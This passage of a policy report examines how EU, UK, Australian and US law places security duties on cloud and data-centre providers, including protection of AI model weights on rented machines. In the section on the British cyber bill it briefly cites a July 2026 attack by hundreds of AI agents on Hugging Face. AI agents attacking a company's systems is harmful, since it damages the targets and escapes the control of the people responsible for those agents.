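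The Lisbon bank's supervisor would then have to give the bank time to leave. DORA requires banks to have exit plans for suppliers of critical functions, but a bank with such a plan would still have to rewrite any software built around one provider's database. Moving a whole bank could easily take two years, and the move is itself risky. In April 2018 the British bank TSB transferred its customers to a new computer platform over a weekend, and up to 1.9 million people lost access to their accounts. British regulators later fined it £48.65 million. The supervisor would have to ask whether such a move was riskier than the fault it wanted to avoid, and DORA requires it to consider the danger to the bank's continuity before making an order.

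The difficulty grows with the number of banks. If supervisors ordered every European bank to leave the same provider, other providers might not have enough spare capacity, and the industry would end up depending on fewer companies than before. Because the provider knows this, a threat to stop all use of a leading cloud is hardly credible except after a catastrophic breach, when many customers would want to leave anyway.

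The threat of a narrower order is more believable. Supervisors can suspend the "deployment" of a service as well as its use, which seems to let them stop banks from putting new systems on a cloud while existing ones keep running. That would reduce the provider's future sales without disrupting existing bank accounts, much as the cap on TD Bank's assets limits its growth without closing its branches. Supervisors could also suspend a single product, such as a database, for which the bank has a substitute. The EU could strengthen these threats by making it cheaper for banks to switch providers. Its Data Act already gives cloud customers a right to switch and is due to ban switching charges in January 2027.

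### The British regime for critical suppliers

In the UK, the Treasury designates suppliers, usually on the advice of the Bank of England and the two financial regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Under *Part XVIII Recognised investment exchanges, clearing houses, CSDs and other parties* of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Treasury may designate a supplier only if its failure "could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system".

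The regulators' rules came into effect on 1 January 2025 but bound nobody until the Treasury's first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026. These covered the European companies through which Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle sell cloud services. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the Treasury added five more companies on 17 November. Of these, BlackRock and Bloomberg supply investment technology and data, among other things, while Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 provide payments and other financial software. None of the nine companies is a specialist AI developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

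The four cloud companies must now test how they would cope with serious disruption, report incidents in stages and assess their own compliance, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. Regulators can also require a review by an outside expert. The duties cover only services that matter to financial stability. Designation is not a licence to operate, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*. Banks remain responsible for choosing and checking their suppliers.

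British regulators have more direct authority than the EU's lead overseer, because they can make binding rules for a critical supplier and direct it to act. They don't require the supplier to set up a British subsidiary, and three of the first four suppliers designated are Irish or Luxembourg companies. However, the British statute doesn't let regulators fine a supplier. They can publicly criticise it, restrict its dealings with financial firms or, in the worst case, forbid it to serve those firms.

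A ban addressed to the supplier would cause the same problem as an order addressed to the bank in Lisbon, because a British bank would still lose the computers it runs on. But the regulators can give the supplier a direct order first, so they may need a ban less often. A company that would argue about a recommendation may be more reluctant to disobey a legal direction, even if no fine follows, since its other customers include governments and its lawyers will advise it to obey.

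After the regulators published their final rules in November 2024, AWS wrote that it was preparing on the assumption that the Treasury would designate it a critical third party. By making their intentions clear, the regulators had evidently influenced AWS before they had any power over it, though outsiders cannot tell how much the company changed.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

On 20 October 2025 a fault at AWS's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted services around the world for about 15 hours. In Britain it affected customers of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland, as well as the tax authority's website. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* cites the outage as evidence of how much British finance depends on a few suppliers.

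An error in AWS's own software caused the outage, with no attacker involved. Many AWS services rely on a database called DynamoDB, which other computers find through an internet address that AWS updates automatically. One of two copies of the updating program fell behind the other. It installed an old list of addresses just as the faster copy was deleting old lists, so the faster copy deleted the list in use and left the database's address blank. Programs that needed the database could no longer find it. AWS restored the address in under three hours, but clearing the backlog and repairing the damage in dependent systems took most of the day.

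Neither regime had yet designated AWS. The European list came out four weeks later. In Britain the chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the government why it had not used its powers, and in January 2026 the committee called for the main AI and cloud providers to be designated by the end of the year.

Designation would probably not have prevented the fault. AWS's engineers had missed a rare timing error in their own software, and a financial regulator with a few specialists is unlikely to have found it. Supervisors could do more about the consequences. Some of AWS's worldwide functions, such as changes to users' access permissions, depended on its Virginia region, so a customer with all its data in Europe could still have trouble. An overseer can ask a provider which functions would fail in Europe if that region failed. British regulators can require a test of this and direct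 the provider to act on the result, while the EU's lead overseer could only recommend the change.

Banks can also protect themselves by using more than one cloud. The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* reports that Form3, which moves payments for banks, runs its service on several clouds at once so that payments continue when one fails. This costs money because the company has to build and maintain its software for each cloud, and a bank with thousands of older programs would find it much harder than a firm that designed its systems for several clouds.

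### General security duties under NIS2

DORA and the British regime apply to the few suppliers that the financial sector depends on. The EU's NIS2 Directive imposes security duties on medium-sized and large cloud and data-centre companies, whoever their customers are. Its size test is based on finances as well as staff numbers, so a company with 30 employees and several thousand expensive chips is still covered.

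Senior managers must approve the company's security measures and can be held liable if the company breaks the rules. The measures include plans for handling incidents and keeping services running, checks on suppliers, staff training, access controls and encryption where appropriate. A directive normally leaves the details to each country, but in October 2024 the European Commission issued an implementing regulation that sets common requirements for cloud and data-centre companies. The regulation requires background checks on staff in sensitive roles, where the law allows them, and physical protection such as controlled entrances and defences against fire and power failure.

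The implementing regulation also defines when an incident is serious enough to report. Among its tests are these:

| | Cloud service | Data-centre service |
|---|---|---|
| Complete failure | More than 30 minutes | Any length |
| Partial failure | More than an hour, if it affects over 5% of EU users or over a million of them, whichever is fewer | More than an hour |
| Suspected attack on data | Any attack that compromises data connected with the service | The same |
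| Break-in | No separate test | Any compromise of physical access to the data centre |

The company must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must then send a final report within a month of that notification.

These tests would cover some thefts of AI models. If a bribed technician copied a customer's model weights from a storage drive, the cloud provider would have to report it even if no service had stopped. If a thief used a developer's stolen password, the provider would probably have nothing to report, because customers are responsible for their own accounts. NIS2 does not count in-house data centres as data-centre services, so a developer that trains its own models on its own cluster may have none of these duties, although it would have them if it rented the cluster out.

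NIS2 requires each country to set a maximum fine of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for companies in the most important class, which includes large cloud and data-centre providers. For the provider with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum would be at least €2 billion, four times the most it could owe under DORA for obstructing its overseer. Authorities can also issue binding instructions. On paper, NIS2 is therefore stricter towards an insecure provider than DORA, the specialised law for critical providers. The two laws apply together, and DORA requires the lead overseer to take NIS2 into account, according to Springlex's *Article 35 Powers of the Lead Overseer*.

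In the EU, only the country where a cloud or data-centre company mainly makes its cyber security decisions has jurisdiction over it. If a company makes those decisions in Amsterdam and keeps its chips in Finland, the Dutch authority supervises it and asks the Finnish authority for help when someone has to visit the building. A company with no establishment in the EU must appoint a representative in an EU country where it offers services, and that country supervises it.

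This spares companies from conflicting instructions, but gives a heavy workload to the small countries where American cloud providers have their European headquarters. Member states had until October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law. In May 2025 the Commission formally warned 19 of them, including Ireland and Luxembourg, that they had not fully done so. The detailed rules for cloud companies applied directly, but without national legislation regulators had few means of enforcing them.

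NIS2 requires companies that register internet domain names to collect each customer's name, email address and telephone number, and to have procedures for verifying them, because police and security researchers want to know who is behind a fraudulent website. Nothing comparable applies to customers who rent computers. The domain-name rule shows that European legislators had no objection in principle to making internet companies identify their customers, and they could extend the duty to companies that rent out large clusters in a later law.

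### The British cyber security bill

NIS2 does not apply in the UK because it has left the EU. The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would update 2018 regulations that already cover cloud companies. The House of Commons considered the House of Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Lords were due to take the bill up again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

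The bill would extend security duties to data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if the owner uses them only for its own business, according to Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School*. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, these thresholds equal roughly 700 and 7,000 H100s. A large AI developer with its own data centre in Britain would therefore have security duties that it might avoid in the EU. The lower threshold is coincidentally close to the 758 H100s at which the American rental rule begins to apply. The British government chose the 1-megawatt threshold with power supplies and essential services in mind, and the number of chips has no legal significance.

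Companies would have to send a first notice of an incident within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours, then identify and notify the customers it had probably harmed. According to Business Quarter, the duty would also cover incidents that affect the security of systems without interrupting service, as a careful theft of a model would. Felix writes in *Building a resilient nation* that the largest fines would be £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, and that ministers could give companies binding directions for reasons of national security.

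Such directions come closer than anything in DORA or NIS2 to an order to cut off a dangerous customer. A minister might be able to order a provider to disconnect a customer that was using rented machines to attack the provider's own systems. The power seems much less likely to apply to a customer that trains a worrying model without breaking into anything, since the bill is about threats to the computer systems of essential services.

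The government's own amendments to the bill would let ministers set up a scheme that could require companies to submit technology purchases to the Cabinet Office for security clearance before signing, according to Lord Holmes in Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. BIS had a similar aim when it asked foreign data centres to keep out Chinese equipment. Members of the Lords also tried to widen the bill. Lord Tarassenko proposed giving statutory powers to the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models, citing the July 2026 attack by hundreds of AI agents on the AI company Hugging Face. Lord Birt wanted a single regulator for cyber resilience. The government resisted this, so cloud companies and data centres would answer to different regulators.

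### When the Australian government may step in

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 goes further than the European laws. Since December 2021 it has allowed the government to direct the response to a serious cyber attack on critical infrastructure and, as a last resort, to have specialists from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals-intelligence agency, work inside the operator's systems. The Act covers "critical data storage or processing" assets, so a data centre can qualify alongside power stations and ports (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026).

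The government must first try to work with the operator voluntarily. If that fails, the head of the Department of Home Affairs applies to the minister for permission to use one of the powers. According to the department's diagram of the process, *CI government assistance in practice*, the minister must be satisfied that the incident is affecting a critical asset, that there is a material risk of serious prejudice to Australia's national interests, and that no other regulatory system could resolve the problem. The powers also have further conditions.

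| Power | What the government may do | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Information direction | Order the operator to provide information about the incident | The order is proportionate and technically feasible |
| Action direction | Order the operator to do something, or not to do it | The operator is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps itself |
| Intervention request | Ask ASD to act inside the operator's systems | As for an action direction, but an action direction would not work, and the prime minister and defence minister agree |

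During an intervention, ASD may analyse the operator's computers, install programs on them, copy, change or delete data, and disconnect machines from the network. It may not use the operator's computers to strike back at the attacker. An authorisation lasts at most 20 days, though the minister can make a new one. Ignoring an action direction is a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison for an individual. An operator that obeys in good faith is protected from customers' claims for damages.

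In 2024 Parliament extended the directions from cyber attacks to all serious incidents, such as floods or the aftermath of a large data theft, but still allowed interventions only for cyber incidents, according to Parliament of Australia's *Security of Critical Infrastructure and Other Legislation Amendment (Enhanced Response and Prevention)*. There seems to be no public record of ASD taking over an operator's systems under the Act.

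Technology companies opposed the intervention power when Parliament examined it in 2021. Microsoft argued that the people who run a complicated system understand it best, and that outsiders who step in during an attack with incomplete information could make matters worse. Amazon and Google objected especially to letting the government install software on their machines. A large cloud spreads each customer's work over shared hardware and software, so a program meant to help one hospital could disrupt thousands of other customers or create a new vulnerability. Industry groups added that other governments, including less scrupulous ones, would copy the power.

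The technical objection is strong for the largest clouds. ASD's staff are skilled, but they have not spent years working on Amazon's internal tools, and the AWS outage shows that even Amazon's engineers can be surprised by how one part of the system affects another. The objection is weaker for a small operator with 2,000 chips, ordinary software and two security specialists, which may be unable to deal with a foreign intelligence service. The Act partly reflects this difference, since the government can intervene only where the operator is unwilling or unable to act, and a provider such as Microsoft would seldom be either.

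Companies also complained that interventions need no independent approval. The minister needs the agreement of two colleagues, but not of a judge or an outside technical expert. Lander & Rogers point out that decisions under these powers are exempt from Australia's main statute on judicial review. A company could still go to court under the constitution, but on narrower grounds and probably after ASD had finished. The government relies on supervision after the event. According to CISC's *Government Assistance*, the head of the department must report each use of the powers to Parliament's intelligence committee, and the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, who oversees the spy agencies, can examine what ASD did. A judge on call could approve an intervention within hours, as judges do with urgent search warrants, so the need for speed does not fully explain why the Act doesn't require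 independent approval.

Australia's law would give an AI regulator the fastest and most intrusive powers of any described here, but it applies to relatively few AI clusters. A data centre generally becomes a critical asset because of its customers, chiefly governments and operators of other critical infrastructure that store important data there. Those operators must tell the provider that it holds such data. A Sydney data centre with 10,000 chips rented only to start-ups would probably not qualify, and ASD could not then enter its systems under the Act, even if intruders were copying a start-up's most capable model.

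## Security duties passed to cloud providers through their customers

The US government imposes security requirements on cloud providers through their customers more than most regulators do. Its agencies rent from the big commercial clouds, and so do many contractors for the Defense Department (which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025).

Suppose a 40-person company makes valves for Navy submarines and keeps its drawings on rented servers. The Navy has a contract with a shipyard, the shipyard has one with the valve maker, and the valve maker has one with a cloud provider. The Navy can't give the provider orders, and the provider may not know that it is storing submarine drawings. If the Navy wants the provider to protect them, the requirement has to pass through all three contracts.

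### How a cloud service gets federal approval

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which began in 2011, spares agencies from each having to examine the same cloud service. It has traditionally had three levels, based on how much harm a breach could do. In the version FedRAMP adopted in 2023, Low has 156 security controls, Moderate has 323 and High has 410. A control might be a rule on who may enter the server room or how quickly the provider must install security updates.

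The provider writes a system security plan that explains how its service meets each control, and hires an accredited assessor to test the service. A federal agency reads the plan and the assessor's report and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Other agencies can reuse these documents, although each formally makes its own decision. After approval, the provider scans for weaknesses every month and an assessor tests the service again every year.

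The approval covers a named service, not the whole company, so a customer can choose a provider with an approved service and still buy one that is not approved. Microsoft, for instance, sells ordinary Office 365 and a separate version, GCC High, for customers with sensitive government data.

One approval lets a provider sell to the whole federal market, so a large provider has a good commercial reason to seek it. A company that rents chips only to AI start-ups has no such reason. The Diffusion Rule would have given some foreign operators a commercial reason to seek approval.

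### The defence clause and the contractor's cloud

Clause 252.204-7012 of the Defense Department's purchasing rules, known as DFARS, covers the protection of sensitive but unclassified defence information. JD Supra's *DOD Issues Memo on FedRAMP Requirements for Defense Contractors* quotes the clause's requirement that a contractor using an outside cloud for such information "require and ensure" that the provider's security is equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate. The provider must also comply with the clause's paragraphs on cyber incidents. Under these, the contractor must report an incident within 72 hours of discovering it, preserve images of the affected machines for at least 90 days, and give the Department access for forensic work. The contractor needs the provider's help to preserve the images and give that access.

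The meaning of "equivalent" was unclear for years, until the Department defined it in a memo released in January 2024. A provider now needs either a FedRAMP authorisation at Moderate or High, or an outside assessment confirming that it meets every Moderate control, according to Crowell & Moring's *No Longer Cloudy*. This is oddly strict on providers without an authorisation, because they must have fixed every weakness found in their assessment, while an authorised provider may have some open weaknesses if it has a plan to fix them.

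Under the memo, the Defense Department holds the contractor accountable for an incident and expects it to coordinate with everyone else involved, according to a specialist interviewed for Federal News Network's *DoD's new memo puts stricter requirements on cloud providers*. For example, if a valve maker supplying a Navy shipyard uses a cloud provider that waits a month to report a break-in, the Navy learns of it a month late. The Navy's contractual claim is against the shipyard. The shipyard can complain to the valve maker, which can complain to a cloud company thousands of times its size.

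The government has enforced the cloud requirement against a customer. The spacesuit maker ILC Dover and its affiliate ILC Astrospace agreed in November 2026 to pay $13 million over alleged security failures between 2018 and 2024. From February 2023 they allegedly kept engineering and manufacturing documents with a cloud provider without ensuring that it met the Moderate standard, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026). A former director of security had alleged that ILC used standard Office 365 for email when it should have used GCC High. *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government over allegedly failing to meet* (Starks, 2026) reported that ILC did not admit liability and that its parent company said it had fixed the problems before settling.

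The cloud provider paid nothing, and if the former director was right about the email, it did nothing wrong. It sold an ordinary product to a customer that should have bought a different one. Making the customer liable works well in such a case, because only the customer knows what kind of documents it has.

### Who checks the contractor

For most of the clause's history, contractors graded their own security. They start with 110 points, one for each control in the federal standard NIST SP 800-171, and lose one, three or five points for each control they haven't implemented. Missing an important control usually loses them several points, so the total can fall well below zero. ILC's failures would have given it scores of −59 and 21, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026). Outside consultants had told ILC that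 dozens of controls were missing, but it did not report those scores to the Department.

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) was meant to end this reliance on self-grading. It has three levels, and contractors and subcontractors need the level a contract requires to win it. Those with the more sensitive information generally need Level 2, which covers the same 110 controls. A cloud provider that stores this information for a contractor needs the FedRAMP authorisation or an equivalent assessment, but not its own CMMC certificate. The contractor's assessor then checks the provider's authorisation or assessment, and whether the contractor has done its own share of the security work.

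In September 2025, the Department published the rule that put CMMC into contracts (Federal Register, 2025). Contractors mostly assessed themselves in the first phase. The second phase was to make outside assessments a general condition of Level 2 contracts from 10 November 2026, but the Department suspended it four months before that date. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" for driving innovative companies out of defence work. A September memo then told contracting officers to remove requirements for third-party assessments, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*.

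The complaint about CMMC's cost is serious. The head of SmartCert, which has five employees, told a House subcommittee in November that preparing for and passing an assessment would cost the company just under $200,000, or about $40,000 per employee. He wanted the Department to keep the standard but mark more precisely which information needed protection, so that fewer companies would have to pay. Such a bill would be negligible for an AI developer renting $100 million worth of chips, so the cost complaint has little force for frontier AI.

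The Cyber AB, which accredits CMMC's assessors, responded to the suspension by calling self-assessment a proven failure (Cyber AB). It has an obvious interest in promoting outside assessment, but ILC's unreported scores support its claim. Kirsten Davies, the Department's chief information officer, objected instead that CMMC relied too much on assessments at a single point in time, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). For example, a contractor could pass an assessment and switch to a cheaper cloud provider a month later. By late October, her task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), but the suspension was still in force in mid-November.

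The suspension did not affect the clause on cloud providers. A provider without FedRAMP authorisation therefore still needs an outside assessment, but the contractor that must examine the result can assess itself. The Department has promised some government-led assessments in the meantime.

Much of the enforcement comes from employees. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover up to three times its losses from a company that knowingly bills it while breaking a contract's terms, and a whistleblower who starts the case gets a share. ILC's former director of security will receive $2.35 million, about 18% of the settlement. Whistleblowers started the cases behind 11 of the 17 cyber security settlements that Arnold & Porter count under an initiative the Justice Department began in 2021. The amounts vary widely. Johnson Controls agreed to pay $5 million ten days after ILC, according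 to Crowell & Moring's *Two New FCA Cybersecurity Settlements Highlight The Importance Of Mastering The Basics* (2026). Honeywell Aerospace had settled for $2,042,518 in September, according to the Justice Department's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M to Settle False Claims* (2026).

Whistleblowers can see things that a visiting assessor can't, and the government pays them only if it recovers money. But 17 settlements in five years is a small number for so many contractors, and settlements come long after the security failure. The Act also protects only the government's money, so an engineer who reports that an AI developer stores its weights carelessly can't bring a case unless the developer has been billing the government.

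### The digital escorts

The Defense Department had much more leverage over Microsoft than the valve maker has over its cloud provider. It was a huge customer with a direct contract, and its IT agency reviewed Microsoft's security plans. Even so, for nearly a decade senior officials apparently did not know that engineers in China helped to maintain the department's systems.

The Department's cloud rules required anyone handling its most sensitive unclassified data to be a US citizen, US national or permanent resident. This was a problem for Microsoft, which had engineers all over the world. Officials suggested hiring Americans to maintain the federal cloud, but a former Microsoft manager told the investigative news organisation ProPublica that this would have made the cloud prohibitively expensive. Microsoft instead hired "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who carried out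 the foreign engineers' instructions. ProPublica exposed the arrangement in July 2025.

When something needed repair, an engineer in China took on the work and met an escort on a video call. The engineer briefly explained the task and sent the commands, and the escort pasted them into the government's system. Microsoft could therefore claim that the engineer had no direct access. One staffing company, Insight Global, had about 50 escorts, who handled hundreds of these sessions a month. It advertised the escort job at $18 an hour, with a security clearance as the main requirement and technical skills preferred.

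Escorts who can't read code can't reliably check the work of people who write it. A former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the system told ProPublica that if a script had an innocent name but did something malicious, the escorts "would have no idea". Federal guidance on maintenance in secure offices had long called for technically qualified escorts, but it dealt with people working on site.

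Microsoft replied that it also used automated code reviews, audit logs and an internal approval process, and that escorts received special training. These safeguards may have worked, since ProPublica found no proof that an escorted engineer had ever attacked the government. The affair is therefore evidence of a weak control but not of theft.

Microsoft said that it had described the arrangement in its security plans and that the government had approved it. ProPublica obtained the 125-page plan from February 2025. About two-thirds of the way through, the plan stated that screened operators escorted "non-screened personnel" who needed access. It did not mention China or foreign engineers, or disclose that the escorts could be a staffing company's contractors. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the Department's IT agency, reviewed and accepted the plan.

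The outside assessor did not fill the gap. Microsoft hired and paid Kratos to assess it, as FedRAMP requires. Microsoft told ProPublica it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos but not directly to federal officials. Kratos did not answer when asked whether its assessors knew that unscreened staff could include foreigners. A former Microsoft employee claimed that Microsoft was "paying for the outcome you want". Kratos vehemently denied this, pointing to its own accreditation and audits. Even an honest assessor could have missed the problem, because its job was to test whether Microsoft followed the written plan, and the plan omitted the engineers' locations.

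People involved in the work had warned Microsoft about digital escorting from the beginning. In 2024 Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, complained to a Defense Department hotline and wrote to members of Congress. DISA's inspector general interviewed him, closed the case in August and referred it to management. ProPublica later confirmed the practice partly by finding Microsoft's filings on it in the US patent database, according to Slashdot's *How Microsoft's 'Little Workaround' Created a Major Threat to America's Defense Department*.

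Within days of the first article, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for the Department's cloud systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent the company a formal warning, milder than the notice that precedes terminating a contract, and ordered an outside audit. In September the Department changed its rules to allow only people from "non-adversarial countries" to work on its cloud systems and to require escorts to understand the technology they supervise, ProPublica reported. Providers must also log each session, including the engineer's country of origin and every command. The defence act Congress passed that December bans access from China and other adversary countries.

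The new rules still let an engineer in India maintain the Defense Department's systems with a qualified escort, although Hegseth first said that foreign engineers from any country should "NEVER be allowed" to do so. The rules cover only the Defense Department, but Microsoft confirmed to ProPublica that it had used similar escorts in a cloud for other parts of the government, whose users included parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments.

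John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the Department, blamed the failure partly on officials who had not asked "the perfect question". That seems too generous to Microsoft, which knew why the citizenship rule existed, but it does suggest that the duty should require records officials can check. Under the old system, they relied on Microsoft's description of its procedure. The new logs show who did what and from which country, so officials can check them without guessing in advance what the provider might leave out.

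### Model weights on rented machines

Like the Defense Department, an AI developer that rents its chips needs to secure hardware that someone else holds, but it has fewer ways to do so. The cloud provider's technicians repair the machines that hold the developer's model weights, and some may have administrative access to those machines. Legislators in Europe and the United States have begun to require developers to protect the weights, but they mostly leave developers to obtain the protections they need from cloud providers.

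The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the model and its "physical infrastructure". Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Under its safety and security chapter, they state which attackers their security should withstand, including at least non-state outsiders and their own insiders. They also keep a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, encrypt the weights, check the backgrounds of people who could reach them, and limit physical access to the data centre.

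A developer that rents computing hardware can't do all this alone. It needs the provider to tell it which machines hold the weights and who can enter the room that houses them. It also needs the provider to warn it promptly of a serious security breach, such as a theft of weights, because the code gives the developer five days to report a breach after learning of it. The code doesn't require the provider to do any of this. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have signed the code, but as developers of their own models, so their signatures don't oblige them to protect other developers' weights in the same way.

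Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which gives the developer a strong incentive to negotiate security terms with its cloud provider. The Commission can't use the AI Act to order the cloud provider to move a cabinet or dismiss a technician, although a national authority might be able to under NIS2.

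California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders, but the law sets no minimum standard. A developer can therefore comply with a weak framework, though publishing one may harm its reputation. It risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it does less than it promised.

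SB 53 requires developers to report a theft of model weights to the state only if the theft results in death or injury. If a spy copied a model and no one was hurt, the developer would not have to report it under that provision. The law places no security duty on the cloud provider that held the weights.

The US defence act for fiscal 2026 could go furthest. Section 1513, which Congress enacted in December 2025, directs the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI systems it acquires and to put the requirements into its contracts (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The framework covers source code, training data and model weights, along with risks such as insiders and counterfeit parts. Its strictest requirements must offer protection similar to that of national security systems, which include the government's classified networks.

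Section 1513 applies to any company whose contract with the Department involves the "development, deployment, storage, or hosting" of such a system. This covers a cloud provider that hosts a model for the Department under its own contract. If a developer holds the contract and rents the provider's machines, the provider has no agreement with the Department and seems to fall outside the definition. To cover the provider, the Department would have to require the developer to pass on its security duties, as it does for sensitive documents.

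It is also unclear which copies of the weights are covered. A developer may sell the Department nearly the same model it offers to the public and keep copies in a dozen commercial data centres. The definition includes all components involved in developing and deploying the system the Department acquired, which might cover every copy of those weights. But the act also calls for narrowly tailored requirements, and the Department must weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

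None of this binds companies yet. According to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?*, Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework, only for a progress report to Congress that was due by 16 June 2026. The Department must build the framework as an extension of existing programs such as CMMC, and it suspended CMMC's outside assessments less than a month after the report was due. The Department does not appear to have published a draft of the framework or the contract clause.

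### RAND's five security levels

How secure a rented machine must be depends on who might try to steal the model weights on it. The usual measure comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. They identified 38 ways of stealing weights and defined five security levels, each based on the most capable attacker it would probably stop.

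| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and malicious insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
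| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND's SL4 and SL5 measure whether a system would keep out a foreign intelligence agency, which an assessor can't learn just by confirming that FedRAMP's 410 controls are in place. The European code requires developers to defend against roughly the same attackers as SL3. Earlier drafts of the code named SL3, but the final text leaves each developer to define its own security goal.

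No large commercial cloud provider seems to have published an independent assessment against RAND's security levels, so the evidence is indirect. In 2023 Chinese hackers broke into American officials' mailboxes on Microsoft's cloud and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department. A federal review board blamed security lapses at Microsoft. SL4 should stop attackers of this kind, so at least that service fell short of SL4 at the time. But a cluster with few users and tightly limited connections should be easier to defend than an email service.

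Gladstone AI, a consultancy that has advised the US government, interviewed people who build, run and secure AI data centres, and concluded in April 2025 that all of the leading American facilities were vulnerable to Chinese espionage. It relied heavily on unnamed insiders, so outsiders can't check its evidence, and it did not grade individual providers.

The developers don't claim to reach the top security levels either. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, its policy excluded sophisticated insiders and state hackers who specifically target the company from the threats it covered. Nevo and colleagues did not think anyone could reach SL5, the highest level, at the time, and expected developers to need help from national security agencies to do so.

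RAND recommends confidential computing, which would reduce the need to trust the cloud provider. The processor keeps data encrypted in memory and proves to the customer that it is running the expected software, so that the provider's staff can't read the weights. Nvidia's H100 supports this. But in October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses less than $1,000 worth of equipment attached to a server's memory. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors and used them to fake the proof that Nvidia's chips were running in protected mode. The attacker needs physical access to the server, which a bribed technician would have. Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. The developer therefore still needs the provider to supply guards and background checks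 at the data centre.

### When the customer cannot set the terms

A customer's ability to pass security duties on to its cloud provider depends on how much it spends. OpenAI agreed in November 2025 to buy $38 billion worth of computing power from Amazon, and a customer of that size can plausibly ask for separate halls, named technicians and a right to inspect. A small customer, such as a valve maker, will get the standard contract, as will most start-ups. While advanced chips are scarce, a provider can rent them to someone less demanding. Passing on security duties therefore works best for the largest developers, whose model weights are also the most attractive to steal.

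Cloud providers usually give even large customers security certificates rather than let them inspect the facilities. They have good reason, since inspectors from thousands of customers would themselves be a security risk. European banks, whose regulators require audit rights over important suppliers, have compromised on pooled audits, in which several banks send one team to the provider and share the results. AI developers could do the same. As competitors, they might not want to reveal where they keep their models, but a joint team could examine the building and the provider's staff checks without learning which machines hold whose weights.

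Under American health law, the health department can investigate and fine a cloud provider that stores patients' records for a hospital, even though the department has no contract with the provider. Originally, hospitals had to pass privacy duties on to their suppliers by contract, and the government could act only against the hospital. Congress changed this in 2009, and since 2013 companies that store these records have been directly liable for protecting them. The hospital must still sign a contract with its cloud provider.

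A legislature could treat model weights in the same way, making any cloud provider that stores the weights of a model above a certain size answerable to the regulator for protecting them, however weak its customer's bargaining position. The provider might object that it can't tell which files are model weights. Hospital records raise the same problem, and the health department decided in 2016 that a cloud provider is covered even if it holds only encrypted records and has no key. A provider that didn't know it was storing such records has a defence if it fixes the problem within 30 days of when it found out or should have found out. Thirty days would be too long for model weights, which a thief could copy in hours, so a developer would have to tell its provider before uploading them.

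## What a cloud provider can know about its customers

A law can make a cloud provider answerable for files it can't read, as American health law does, but it can't so easily make the provider report facts it has no way of finding out. The 2024 identity proposal and the November 2026 rule on rentals both assume that someone close to the chips knows who is using them, on whose behalf and for what. A provider can usually find out who its customer is, but it has more trouble learning who is behind the customer and often can't tell for certain what the machines are doing.

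### What the provider sees in ordinary operation

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers, large and small, between October 2023 and February 2024, and read providers' privacy policies. The table summarizes their findings.

| Information | Does the provider normally have it? | What it helps to establish | Can the customer falsify or disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, log-in times and IP addresses | Yes | Who the customer is | Yes, much of it |
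| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | How much computing the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | The kind and size of the work | Yes, but the work probably slows down |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | At some providers | The kind and size of the work | Yes, but the work probably slows down |
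| Code, training data and settings | No | Exactly what the customer is doing | Not applicable |

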